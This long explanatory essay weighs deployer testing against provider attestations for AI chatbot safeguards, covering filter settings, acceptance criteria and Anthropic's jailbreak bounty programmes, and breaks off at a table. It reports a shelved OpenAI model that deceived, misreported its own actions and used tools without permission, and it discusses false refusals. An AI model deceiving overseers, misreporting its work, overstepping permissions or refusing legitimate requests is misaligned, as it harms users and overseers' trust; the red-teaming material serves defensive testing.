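# Who should validate deployed AI safeguards, and how much deployer testing can catch

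## What deployed safeguards are, how they fail, and what it means to validate them

A deployed safeguard is any measure in a live AI product for preventing harmful or forbidden behaviour. A chatbot on a company's website usually has several: the model is trained to refuse certain requests, written instructions limit the topics it may discuss, filters scan inputs and outputs, and the chatbot refers some users to a person. One company seldom builds all of these. A bank or retailer typically buys the model and filters, writes the instructions itself, and puts its own name on the chatbot.

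The provider is the organisation that develops the model or the safeguard, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model into a product and offers it to others, and the user is the person typing. (Statutes such as the EU's AI Act define "provider" and "deployer" in their own ways.) *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of large language models, separates integrators, who build prompts, tools and data retrieval around a model, from deployers, who set policy and fit the system into a workflow. It also adds overseers such as regulators. One company often both integrates and deploys, and "deployer" then covers both roles. *LAAF*'s main observation is that none of these parties has a complete view of how the system behaves or what risks it carries, which is true whether or not one company fills both roles. This is largely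 why people dispute who should check the safeguards.

### One chatbot and its layers

A hypothetical pharmacy chain builds a website chatbot to answer customers' questions about prescriptions, opening hours and medicines. The bot uses a provider's model through an API (application programming interface, the channel over which one company's software sends requests to another's). Its two most important requirements are that it must not advise unsafe doses and must direct users in crisis to help. Before launch, ten staff members try 20 prompts each, 200 in all, and see no failures. Once live, the bot will handle 5,000 conversations a day in which one of those two safeguards is needed.

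The innermost safeguard is what the model learned in training. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that it trains its Claude models to handle talk of suicide and self-harm by rewarding appropriate answers, which it identifies using human feedback and its own thinking about Claude's character. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it is aiming for in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides that behaviour into hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. Only the provider can retrain the model. A deployer can read the published policy and watch the model's answers, but the policy is partly a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match it. The company also notes that a model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it, so a deployer cannot expect it to take extra care when a filter is missing.

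The next layer is the deployer's instructions, usually written in a system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation begins. The pharmacy might use it to tell the bot never to exceed the dose on the package leaflet. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the company's own first, the deployer's next and the user's last, so the pharmacy's instructions should override a customer's request. The deployer controls this layer and can read all of it. Providers also write system prompts for their own apps, but these do not carry over to other companies' products. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt behind the Claude apps do not apply to the API, and the company publishes only one of the several versions in use. A product's configuration is its exact combination of model version, instructions, filters, data sources and settings. A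 pharmacist who tried Claude at home has therefore tried a different configuration from the pharmacy's bot.

Filters are separate, smaller models that score text for harm and block it above a threshold. Microsoft's Foundry platform can scan text at four points: the user's message, the final answer and, for agents (models that can operate other software), the request to a tool and the tool's response. The provider builds the filters, and the deployer chooses the thresholds within limits. Microsoft, for instance, lets only customers with special approval switch off the main content filters on the models it sells directly. The settings also affect how much the deployer can see. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes a mode that returns the category, the severity and whether the filter acted, even when the deployer has stopped the filter from blocking. The "off" setting for Google's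 filters returns no scores, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, so a deployer who leaves them off cannot learn what they would have caught.

The last layer is escalation to a person. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own consumer product, a classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and brings up a banner with helplines. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude, the product showed crisis resources, including an option to call or text the American 988 line. But Anthropic's published crisis protocol describes this automatic detection as a feature of its "consumer facing application", so the pharmacy, building on the API, cannot assume that it comes with the model. The pharmacy has to decide what counts as a crisis, which number to show and whether a pharmacist is on duty to take over. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance across the industry, found that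 chatbot products detect and respond to suicide risk in different and often opaque ways.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the deployer can see | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Provider | Published policies and the model's answers | The training and its own test results |
| Instructions | Deployer, within the provider's hard rules | Everything | Little of what the deployer needs them to achieve |
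| Input and output filters | Provider builds them; deployer sets thresholds within limits | Its settings and, in some modes, the scores | How the classifier works |
| Escalation to a person | Deployer, except in the provider's own apps | Everything, including whether anyone answers | Little or nothing |

The user sees none of this, only the reply.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though both are often called "testing" in everyday speech. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on AI testing, takes these definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI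 is a Key Element*, a chapter of a systems engineering handbook, holds that these high-level definitions stay the same when a system contains AI, but that the methods have to change.

Suppose the pharmacy's specification forbids the bot from stating a dose above the maximum on the package leaflet. Verification means checking the bot's answers against the leaflets. A customer who takes a blood thinner asks how much ibuprofen she can have for a sore knee, and the bot correctly quotes the adult maximum. The answer meets the specification but is dangerous, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. Only validation would find this fault, because it lies in the specification itself. Similarly, a crisis safeguard that shows a helpline number whenever a message contains the word "suicide" may pass verification and still do nothing for a desperate customer who never uses the word.

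Verification and validation call for different knowledge. Verification needs a precise specification and a way to measure against it. Validation, according to NIST, requires knowing the use case, the context and the organisation's particular requirements. A model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know the setting but lack the technical insight. A draft international specification on the subject, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, addresses organisations that develop, deploy or use AI.

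NIST uses "testing" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean measuring a defined characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure. The pharmacy's 200 prompts hardly meet that definition. If the ten employees made up their own prompts, agreed on no pass criteria and kept no record, they carried out an ad hoc check. It is closer to validation, since the staff know what customers ask, but nobody could repeat it next month and compare the results.

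### Five kinds of failure

A safeguard can be absent or switched off in the configuration that customers use. It can miss common requests that it should catch, or only rare ones, even when users aren't trying to evade it. It can also fail under deliberate attack or stop working after an update. These distinctions matter because people need different information to detect each kind of failure.

#### Absent or switched off

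Safeguards are missing more often than one might expect, because defaults differ between providers. Microsoft filters text at medium severity by default for models that customers reach through its serverless API, but offers no filtering for certain model types. Google's *Safety settings* gives "off" as the default for the adjustable filters on Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google considers the model safe enough by itself for most uses, and a few protections, such as those for child safety, stay on regardless. A deployer could easily mistake the default, because Google's cloud documentation gives it as "off" in one place, while a list further down the same page still marks "block medium and above" as the default.

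Settings can also cancel each other. On Microsoft's platform, the guardrail that a deployer assigns to an agent fully overrides the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail scans for violence at one level, while the agent's scans at another and leaves out tool calls, so tool calls are not scanned. Some preview controls have no effect when a deployer applies them to an agent. Labels can also mislead. Microsoft's table of thresholds calls "Low" the least restrictive setting, but the table also says that this setting flags everything from low severity upwards, so it ought to block the most. In Copilot Chat, users can turn off harmful-content protection, including protection against self-harm content, within a conversation if the administrator has allowed it.

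To notice a missing safeguard, a tester needs a list of the settings in force at each layer of the live product. Testing through conversation alone is unreliable. If the pharmacy's self-harm filter is off, the model's training may still produce a good answer most of the time, and the responses to the staff's 200 prompts would look the same as if the filter were on.

A dispute before the American midterm elections shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a safeguard did little or was missing from the configuration they tested. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, NPR, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists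 Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic answered that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared API and web answers and found them similar. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards were present but did little. Companies had explained poor results the same way in Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* (2024), saying that their election safeguards would appear in the chatbots first.

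#### Common requests

Unsafe doses are a likely gap of this kind, because neither Microsoft's nor Google's standard filters have a category for a wrong dose of an ordinary medicine. Microsoft's categories cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, attacks on the model, protected material and personal data. Google's cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit and dangerous content, and jailbreaks. The nearest control is Microsoft's "groundedness" feature, which compares an answer with source documents, but it is in preview and does not work for agents. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that generic filters miss inaccurate medical guidance that sounds plausible. They work for an AI governance company and have an interest in the conclusion, but the published category lists support them on this point.

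Scoring rules add to the problem. In the standard Gemini API, Google's filters block text according to the probability that it is unsafe, whatever the severity of the harm. A calm, well-phrased sentence with the wrong number of milligrams in it could score low on probability and still put someone in hospital. (The cloud version of the same API uses both probability and severity by default, and the cloud console uses probability only, so the route by which a deployer sets up the filter changes what the filter does.)

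Ordinary conversations also run longer than one message. In Anthropic's tests of December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations on the subject. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 98.7% and 78%. The two sets of scenarios differ, so the gap is not due only to length, but a tester who sends only single messages is still sampling the easier case. Anthropic also ran these evaluations without its system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the results apply to the model and not to any finished product.

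To notice common failures, someone has to know what customers ask, in their own words and over several turns, and the right answer to each question. For questions about doses, a pharmacist has to read the replies, because a wrong dose raises no error message and may look right to staff without that training.

#### Rare ordinary requests

The pharmacy's bot can fail even when nobody is trying to trick it, for example when a parent converts a child's dose into teaspoons, a customer misspells one drug so that it reads like another, or someone asks about an interaction in a mixture of English and Polish. OpenAI acknowledges that some situations arise only when very many people use a model, and that training cannot prepare it for all of them. If the bot fails in one relevant conversation in a thousand, customers will meet about five failures a day, but a test of 200 prompts would probably miss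 the fault. To find such faults, the tester needs a very large set of varied, realistic cases or logs of real conversations, and a way to pick out the bad answers among thousands of good ones.

#### Deliberate attack

Some users set out to make a safeguard fail. Microsoft's filters distinguish attacks in the user's own prompt from indirect ones, which arrive in material the model reads, such as a document or web page. An attacker chooses words to exploit a weakness and can try again after each refusal, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to the failure rate under attack. Conversely, Burt and colleagues point out that red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, concentrates on edge cases and misses most of the risks in typical use. To find failures under attack, a tester needs permission to try attacks repeatedly and knowledge of both current methods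 and every route by which text reaches the model, including outside suppliers' product pages if the pharmacy's bot reads them.

#### Failure after an update

The best-known case is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, offered to people seeking help. Tessa had been giving weight-loss advice, and NEDA took it down in May 2023, less than 24 hours after receiving screenshots of a troubling conversation from a user. WYSU (2023) reported that, according to NEDA's chief executive, the supplier, Cass, had changed Tessa without NEDA's knowledge or approval so that it could generate new answers. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the bot and insisted that its arrangement with Cass did not allow generative answers. A deployer that does not know what its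 supplier changed has trouble telling whether an attack or an update caused the failure.

Updates can also improve a safeguard. In Anthropic's longer conversations, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios, and the later Opus 4.5 did so in 86%. When versions can differ this much, for better or worse, a deployer can learn little about the next version from a result for the current one. Google does not alter the configurable filter for a model it has already released but may change it for a future model, so a deployer who switches models may also get a new filter. To notice a failure after an update, someone has to know about the change and have earlier results on the same cases to compare. If the pharmacy's staff kept no record of their prompts, they cannot make that comparison.

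### False refusals

The opposite error is a false refusal, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. For example, a customer who asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol and is refused may guess the dose. Tightening a safeguard against harmful answers often produces more false refusals, and *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured this tradeoff. With a filter called Jev screening prompts before they reached a language model, only 2 of 520 harmful prompts from one test set and 15 of 200 from another got an answer. But the filter also blocked 24 harmless prompts, and the model itself refused only three more. Automatic scoring can also miscount refusals. Without the filter, it recorded three refusals of harmless prompts, but one of them was actually a good answer.

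Finding false refusals requires legitimate requests, including some that sound alarming, and a way to tell which layer refused. Deployers cannot always tell. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained on a Microsoft forum that the service refused medical appointment bookings even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest setting, and asked Microsoft to investigate. When a filter blocks a request, Microsoft returns an error naming the category, so an apology in a full sentence more likely came from the model, and loosening the filters would not prevent it.

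The pharmacy's staff were looking for unsafe doses and missed referrals, so a bot that refused every question about medicines and gave out the helpline number would have passed all 200 of their prompts.

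## The case for testing by the deployer

The case for testing by the deployer rests on the deployer's knowledge of what its product is for, who uses it and which configuration it runs. The pharmacy, for example, was best placed to specify that its bot must answer ordinary questions about medicines. Because nobody had written this down, a bot that refused every question about medicines could pass the pharmacy's 200 prompts. A safeguard that works in the provider's own product may also be missing from the deployer's, or behave differently there, so on this view only a test of the finished product counts.

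### What the deployer knows

The same model might answer questions for one company and change customer records for another. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), who propose a method for planning such deployments in *AI-GRACE*, argue that evaluating the model alone cannot justify either use. Even the same sentence can be right in one product and wrong in another. "Ask your pharmacist" is sound advice from a general-purpose chatbot, but it doesn't help a customer on the pharmacy's own website, who thinks she is already asking her pharmacist.

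Deployers can also test a product with the people who will use it. Nava PBC, a company that builds digital services for government, helped to test a chatbot for caseworkers who guide clients through public benefits. A randomised trial with 125 caseworkers measured how seeing the chatbot's responses to realistic client questions affected their accuracy, and 61 caseworkers took part in a 14-week pilot. The account comes from the chatbot's builder, so it is better evidence of how to test such a product than of how well this one works. Still, a laboratory that tests only the model cannot find out whether caseworkers copy its mistakes.

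Providers learn about users in much the same way, from the products they run. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked whom or what to vote for. Nearly every conversation with a county election office's own chatbot would concern voting, but very few test cases would cover it if they were chosen in proportion to Claude.ai's traffic.

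The deployer's knowledge also has gaps. Before launch, the pharmacy knows what customers ask at the counter but not what they will type, and the National Eating Disorders Association said it had not known that its supplier had changed Tessa. It follows from the premises that a test of the finished product is necessary, but not that every other test is worthless. If a model gives dangerous advice in the provider's own tests, the pharmacy can rule it out before building anything.

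Cuneo and colleagues take a middle position that seems right. They would let a company rely on earlier evidence about a component as long as the conditions behind that evidence still hold. In their worked example, a fictional bank already has identity and payment services that are sufficient for ordinary banking, but it must still record the connection between those services and a new AI assistant as "not yet demonstrated".

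### Acceptance testing in software procurement

Software buyers have long had a procedure, called acceptance testing, for checking a finished product against their own needs. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), defines it as formal testing against user needs, requirements and business processes, to determine whether a system meets its acceptance criteria and let the customer decide whether to accept it. ISTQB, which certifies testers, also recognises a contractual form, in which the buyer checks the system against the requirements in the contract.

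The work starts well before there is a product to test. Under ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019), business analysts first establish the organisation's goals, then its specific needs, and from those the requirements for the system. Analysts and testers then work together, early on, to break each requirement into acceptance criteria, so that they agree on what "acceptable" means. Each criterion must be measurable and have a true-or-false result. They derive test cases only after writing the criteria, specifying for each criterion what to enter, in what order, and what the system should return.

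Once the testers have run the cases, someone with authority compares the results with the criteria and decides whether to sign off the system. In a procurement contract, sign-off often releases a payment. If the system fails, the supplier typically gets a fixed period to repair it, and the buyer runs the failed cases again. After repeated failures, the contract may let the buyer pay less, or reject the system and end the contract. Agreeing on the criteria in advance lets the supplier know what it has to deliver and prevents the buyer's managers from deciding, close to launch, that the failures were unimportant.

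A pharmacy that buys a model on a large provider's standard terms may have no such contractual remedies, but it can still decline to launch. Cuneo and colleagues list the options after a failed test as redesign, stronger controls, a narrower scope or no deployment. The pharmacy could narrow the scope, for example, by launching a bot that handles opening hours and prescriptions and passes every question about doses to a person.

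One American state government came close to this procedure before launching a chatbot for its residents. StateTech (2026) reported that staff put the same 50 questions to each model, scored the answers with a written marking guide, and repeated the questions at each model upgrade. IT directors and agency communications staff also tried the tool before its public release. Fifty questions cannot cover much of what a state's residents might ask, but because the questions and marking stayed the same, the state could compare models and versions. The pharmacy could not do this with its 200 improvised prompts.

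### Three criteria for the pharmacy's chatbot

The pharmacy's requirement that the bot "must not advise unsafe doses" is too vague to test. One employee might accept any dose below the leaflet's maximum, while another might expect the bot to ask the customer's age first. ISTQB warns that testers faced with a vague requirement tend to fill it in with their own assumptions, and the resulting tests may be invalid. Cuneo and colleagues recommend that each requirement state the claim, the test method, the pass criterion, the population and workload it covers, the version, and how the testers will treat uncertainty.

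The pharmacy might write these three criteria, all with invented numbers:

| | Unsafe doses | Customers in crisis | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The bot never states a dose that the package leaflet warns against for the customer described, including one who mentions other medicines | When a customer signals suicidal thoughts, the bot's next reply gives a helpline number and offers a handover to a person | The bot answers questions that the pharmacy's counter staff would answer |
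| **Method** | Pharmacists write four questions on each of 150 medicines; testers ask each question three times; two pharmacists mark all 1,800 replies separately | Crisis counsellors write 300 conversations of one to ten messages, half of them without the word "suicide", and mark the replies; testers also take up the handover 20 times | Staff collect 400 questions from the counter and the phone line, including some that sound alarming; a pharmacist marks each reply as an answer or a refusal |
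| **Threshold** | No reply with such a dose | At least 297 of the 300 conversations pass, and a person answers all 20 handovers within two minutes | No more than 8 refusals |
| **Version tested** | Configuration 12: the dated model version, system prompt, filter settings and leaflet data on file | Configuration 12, with the normal staff rota | Configuration 12 |

The testers ask each dose question three times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. They use a copy of the live website, with every filter and data source connected. Cuneo and colleagues insist that a test must run through the actual connections between the parts, because the model and the filter may fail when combined, even if each works alone.

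Each criterion has its own threshold, and the pharmacy should not combine the results into one score, because ten dangerous doses across the 2,500 replies and conversations would still leave that score at 99.6%. The fictional bank in *AI-GRACE* keeps its criteria separate for the same reason. It treats a payment to the wrong person as a critical case, and every critical case must come out as expected. It judges cost per resolved request separately, against its conventional service.

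The crisis threshold of 297 out of 300 is uncomfortable because it lets the pharmacy launch a bot that failed one test conversation in a hundred, and a named person should sign for that decision. A threshold of 300 would look better but might prevent any bot from launching, including one that would have reached customers who would otherwise have talked to nobody.

Marking the doses alone would also take each of the two pharmacists 30 hours, at one minute per reply. Ten employees with 20 prompts each could finish the ad hoc check in a morning, which may help explain why a company would prefer it.

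### The seven-chatbot voting test

The premise that safeguards differ between the provider's product and everyone else's came up publicly before the midterms, in a voting test commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how Dewey Digital put common voter questions about 63 House, Senate and governors' races to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October, the firm had analysed 151,872 answers and more than 1.5 million citations. Accuracy differed substantially between platforms, and also between questions in English and Spanish.

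NPR reported in November that 14% of chatbot answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive on the API, but the nonprofit replied that its web results were comparable. The two explanations have different consequences for deployers.

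If Anthropic is right, a company that built a voter-information bot on the API in October got a Claude that lacked some of the protections in the Claude app. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) credits Anthropic's safeguards with pointing people to reliable sources, but the company could not have assumed that its own bot did the same, which is the argument for testing by the deployer. If the nonprofit is right, the interface made little difference, and a good test of Anthropic's own app would have been enough to warn everyone building on the model.

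The public exchange does not settle whether the API made Claude's answers worse. Two interfaces can have similar overall error rates and still fail on different questions, so "comparable" results do not rule out a missing safeguard. "May have been inactive" is also a weak claim, given that it comes from the one company that could check which safeguards were running.

A similar test in January 2024 had the same problem. About 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five leading models through developer interfaces (APIs) and rated half of the responses inaccurate. In the Las Vegas Sun, the organisers acknowledged that APIs do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but said that other AI services rely on them. The second point matters more to a deployer, whose product is one of those services. An API test is closer to the pharmacy's bot than a test of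 the Claude app would be, but it still leaves out the pharmacy's instructions, filters and leaflets.

The products also changed around the time of the study. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it would add official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, to the Claude chatbot, according to *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), a report in The News International. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. An error rate for all of October may therefore combine results from two versions of Claude, and may no longer describe Copilot.

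### Changes that void an earlier result

A test result applies to the configuration that was tested. Around 2 February 2026, partway through the study of voter questions in States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links. The lists gave no guidance and did not consistently advise voters to visit official state sources. The change was uneven across topics and seemed to affect election questions more than most. The AI could have passed a test in January that required every answer to direct voters to an official source, then failed the same test in February. Its accuracy score might even have improved, because a list of links contains few statements that can be wrong.

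When the researchers asked Google's AI the reason for the change, its reply mentioned accuracy and fewer invented facts, but also making AI search easier to monetize. A model's account of its maker's business decisions is poor evidence, so a deployer is better off comparing outputs from before and after the change.

Providers may also give little notice of changes. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes a late August 2026 update to Google's consumer Gemini app, with release notes that mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users then complained that the app refused harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The article is unsigned and relies largely on complaints, so it cannot establish how common the refusals were or that the filters caused them. If the complaints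 are accurate, the pharmacy could detect this kind of change by rerunning its false-refusal test in September.

Deployers also invalidate their own test results when they edit the system prompt, because one new sentence can affect every reply. Suppose customers complain that the bot is evasive, and the pharmacy adds an instruction to answer directly. The bot may now refuse less often but also stop asking whether the customer takes anything else. A retest that covered only refusals would show the improvement and miss the dropped question.

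Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a company's own examples, alters the same internal parameters that hold the model's trained refusals. It can weaken those refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. This is perhaps the strongest argument for testing by the deployer, because the provider's published results describe the model before fine-tuning, and the provider may never have tested the altered version.

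People's use of a product can change even when the product doesn't. Anthropic found that more than 5% of American Claude.ai conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the week it had sampled before the midterms. People were also much more likely to want help deciding how to vote when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures than about other contests. A test set that matched ordinary use in September would not have represented use in November well.

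Cuneo and colleagues name changes in behaviour, cost, obligations, data, models, tools, dependencies, scale or authority as reasons to reassess, and recommend repeating only the tests that the change affects. When their fictional bank adds a new source of bills, it repeats the checks on data quality, privacy, suppliers and hidden instructions in documents. It can keep its evidence about payment approvals if that part of the system has not changed. For the pharmacy, the triggers might look like this:

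| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model version, fine-tuning or any edit to the system prompt | All three sets of cases |
| New filter or filter threshold | Crisis and false-refusal cases, then a sample of dose questions |
| New medicines or revised leaflets | Dose questions on the medicines affected |
| New helpline number or staff rota | The 20 handovers |
| New ability, such as ordering repeat prescriptions | New criteria first, because the old ones do not cover it |
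| New group of customers, language or seasonal illness | All three sets, with new cases added |
| No known change | A small fixed sample every week |

The weekly sample is meant to catch unannounced changes. It would miss many small shifts, but it would probably reveal within days that a filter had stopped working completely or that a bot had begun refusing most questions.

### How far the comparison with software holds

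Acceptance tests check stated requirements under expected use, but many safeguard failures come from requirements nobody stated or from users trying to cause a failure. The pharmacy's own dose criterion, for example, covers only customers who mention their other medicines. If a customer takes a blood thinner and does not think to mention it, the bot will give the leaflet's ordinary maximum and the reply will pass. A careful pharmacist would have asked about other medicines, but the criterion does not require the bot to ask. The team can add that rule once someone notices the gap, but acceptance testing does not reliably reveal it.

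Tessa is a harder case. According to the association, its arrangement with the supplier did not allow the bot to generate new answers. A team testing a bot with fixed replies would have had little reason to write criteria for weight-loss advice.

Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can often trace a fault to particular lines of code and correct them. Developers usually cannot do this with a tendency that a model acquired in training, and retraining to remove it may change other behaviour. The pharmacy may do better to work around the model. Cuneo and colleagues recommend enforcing serious prohibitions, where feasible, by means that do not depend on the model's own interpretation. For example, ordinary software could compare every dose in a reply with a table of maximums and hold back any reply that exceeds one. The pharmacy could test that software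 by conventional methods.

Acceptance testing covers deliberate attack more than the simple comparison suggests. ISTQB's acceptance testing syllabus includes security. It also includes exploratory testing, in which testers devise new cases as they learn how the system behaves, and beta testing, in which outside users try the product before general release. The fictional bank's criteria also cover some attacks. For example, the system must reject a payment if anyone changes the recipient after the customer has approved it.

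That rule works because the bank can completely describe the forbidden outcome, however the attacker brings it about. The pharmacy can't describe every case of "dangerous medical advice" that its bot must not give, and its testers can try only the attacks they have thought of or heard about. A provider that serves thousands of companies can see many more attacks.

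## The case for relying on the provider's tests and attestations

A provider sees attacks on many companies' products. It can also look inside the model, pay skilled people to attack it, and fix the weaknesses they find. If it does this well, thousands of deployers can skip the same work. On this view, the pharmacy should ask for the provider's results and build on them. Those results come as attestations, which are the provider's formal statements about what its safeguards do and how it tested them.

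### What the provider can do that a deployer cannot

A deployer has no good way to test some safeguards. The pharmacy's bot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but the staff don't know what someone trying to make one would need to ask, and they couldn't tell a working answer from a wrong one. It would also be bad if every retailer with a chatbot tried to extract such an answer.

The provider can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. A customer who reaches the model through an API, such as the pharmacy, can't see them and so can't build safeguards that use them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that Anthropic trained to detect harmful content from these activations. It adds almost no computation, because the model already produces the activations. It and a text filter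 were also less likely to make the same mistakes than two text filters were, so combining it with a text filter gave better protection than either alone.

Providers can also measure very low rates on live traffic. Anthropic ran the combined system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. The pharmacy's 200 prompts would probably not have triggered it at all.

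A deployer that finds a fault in a provider's filter can report it or work around it, but the provider can fix it for everyone. Anthropic, for instance, patched weaknesses that government testers had found in its early classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public records of a provider attacking its own safeguard, in this case Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden. A language model uses the rules to write examples for training the filters. One filter reads the user's message, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

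Anthropic recruited testers for a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academic researchers, professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and motivated newcomers. About 183 actively took part. Anthropic told them how the system was built, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the safeguard across nearly a whole subject. It estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though this may be too high because it relied partly on their own reports.

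None of the 113 reports participants submitted got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When Anthropic required full detail, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six across all of their reports. Many of the higher scores came more from weaknesses in the automatic grading than in the filters. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000.

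If a thousand deployers each repeated this exercise, they would need 4.7 million hours in total, or more than 2,000 working years, which is a good reason to do it once in one place.

Anthropic traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one report to a programming error. The filter had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the software around it kept sending up to about a hundred words of text after the flag. The participants found the error only because they were attacking an assembled system. A deployer that writes its own software around a provider's filter could make a similar mistake, and the provider's tests would not find it.

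The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a more practical version, whose filters cut the success rate of machine-generated attack prompts from 86% without filters to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But the people in the reward programme had not attacked this version. A deployer who cited both the thousands of hours of red teaming and the small rise in refusals as evidence for one system would be combining results from two.

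*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the research, reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in February 2025 trying to get a public demonstration to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the week, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four $55,000 in total. The demonstration was easier to break than a live product because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the week.

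Anthropic found more weaknesses when it tested the older design further, so its researchers had one filter read the question and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused |
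|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours' work on average | 0.073% |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | None in the reward programme | 0.036% |
| Production system, which also reads activations | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

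The earlier design was clearly the weakest, but there is little evidence that the production system is stronger than the one before it. If the two were equally strong, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce between one and two high-risk attacks, and they produced one. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards during the series, so the rates are only roughly comparable. The production system's clearer advantage is that it needs less than a twentieth of the extra computing that the earlier design did. This matters because a provider may not keep a safeguard running on every request if it needs a lot of computing.

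The reward programme for the third system found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside it did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A provider's paid attackers can therefore miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers find.

Anthropic later published similar tests of Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. SC Media reported that a public reward programme involving about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreaks, but two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private programme with 2,000 submissions produced none.

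### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Provider testing can also keep a model from reaching deployers. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to access outside tools when that could be unsafe.

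The pharmacy might eventually have noticed that its bot was claiming to have ordered a prescription when it had not. To notice, the pharmacy would have needed a product that placed orders and someone to check those orders against the conversations, and by then customers might have missed their medicines. OpenAI could compare the new model with the old one before any customer had either model, and could withdraw the new one from every deployer with a single decision.

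### Forms of attestation

A provider can vouch for its safeguards in several ways, and the documents differ in what they commit anyone to.

| Form | Claim | Who stands behind it | What the deployer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
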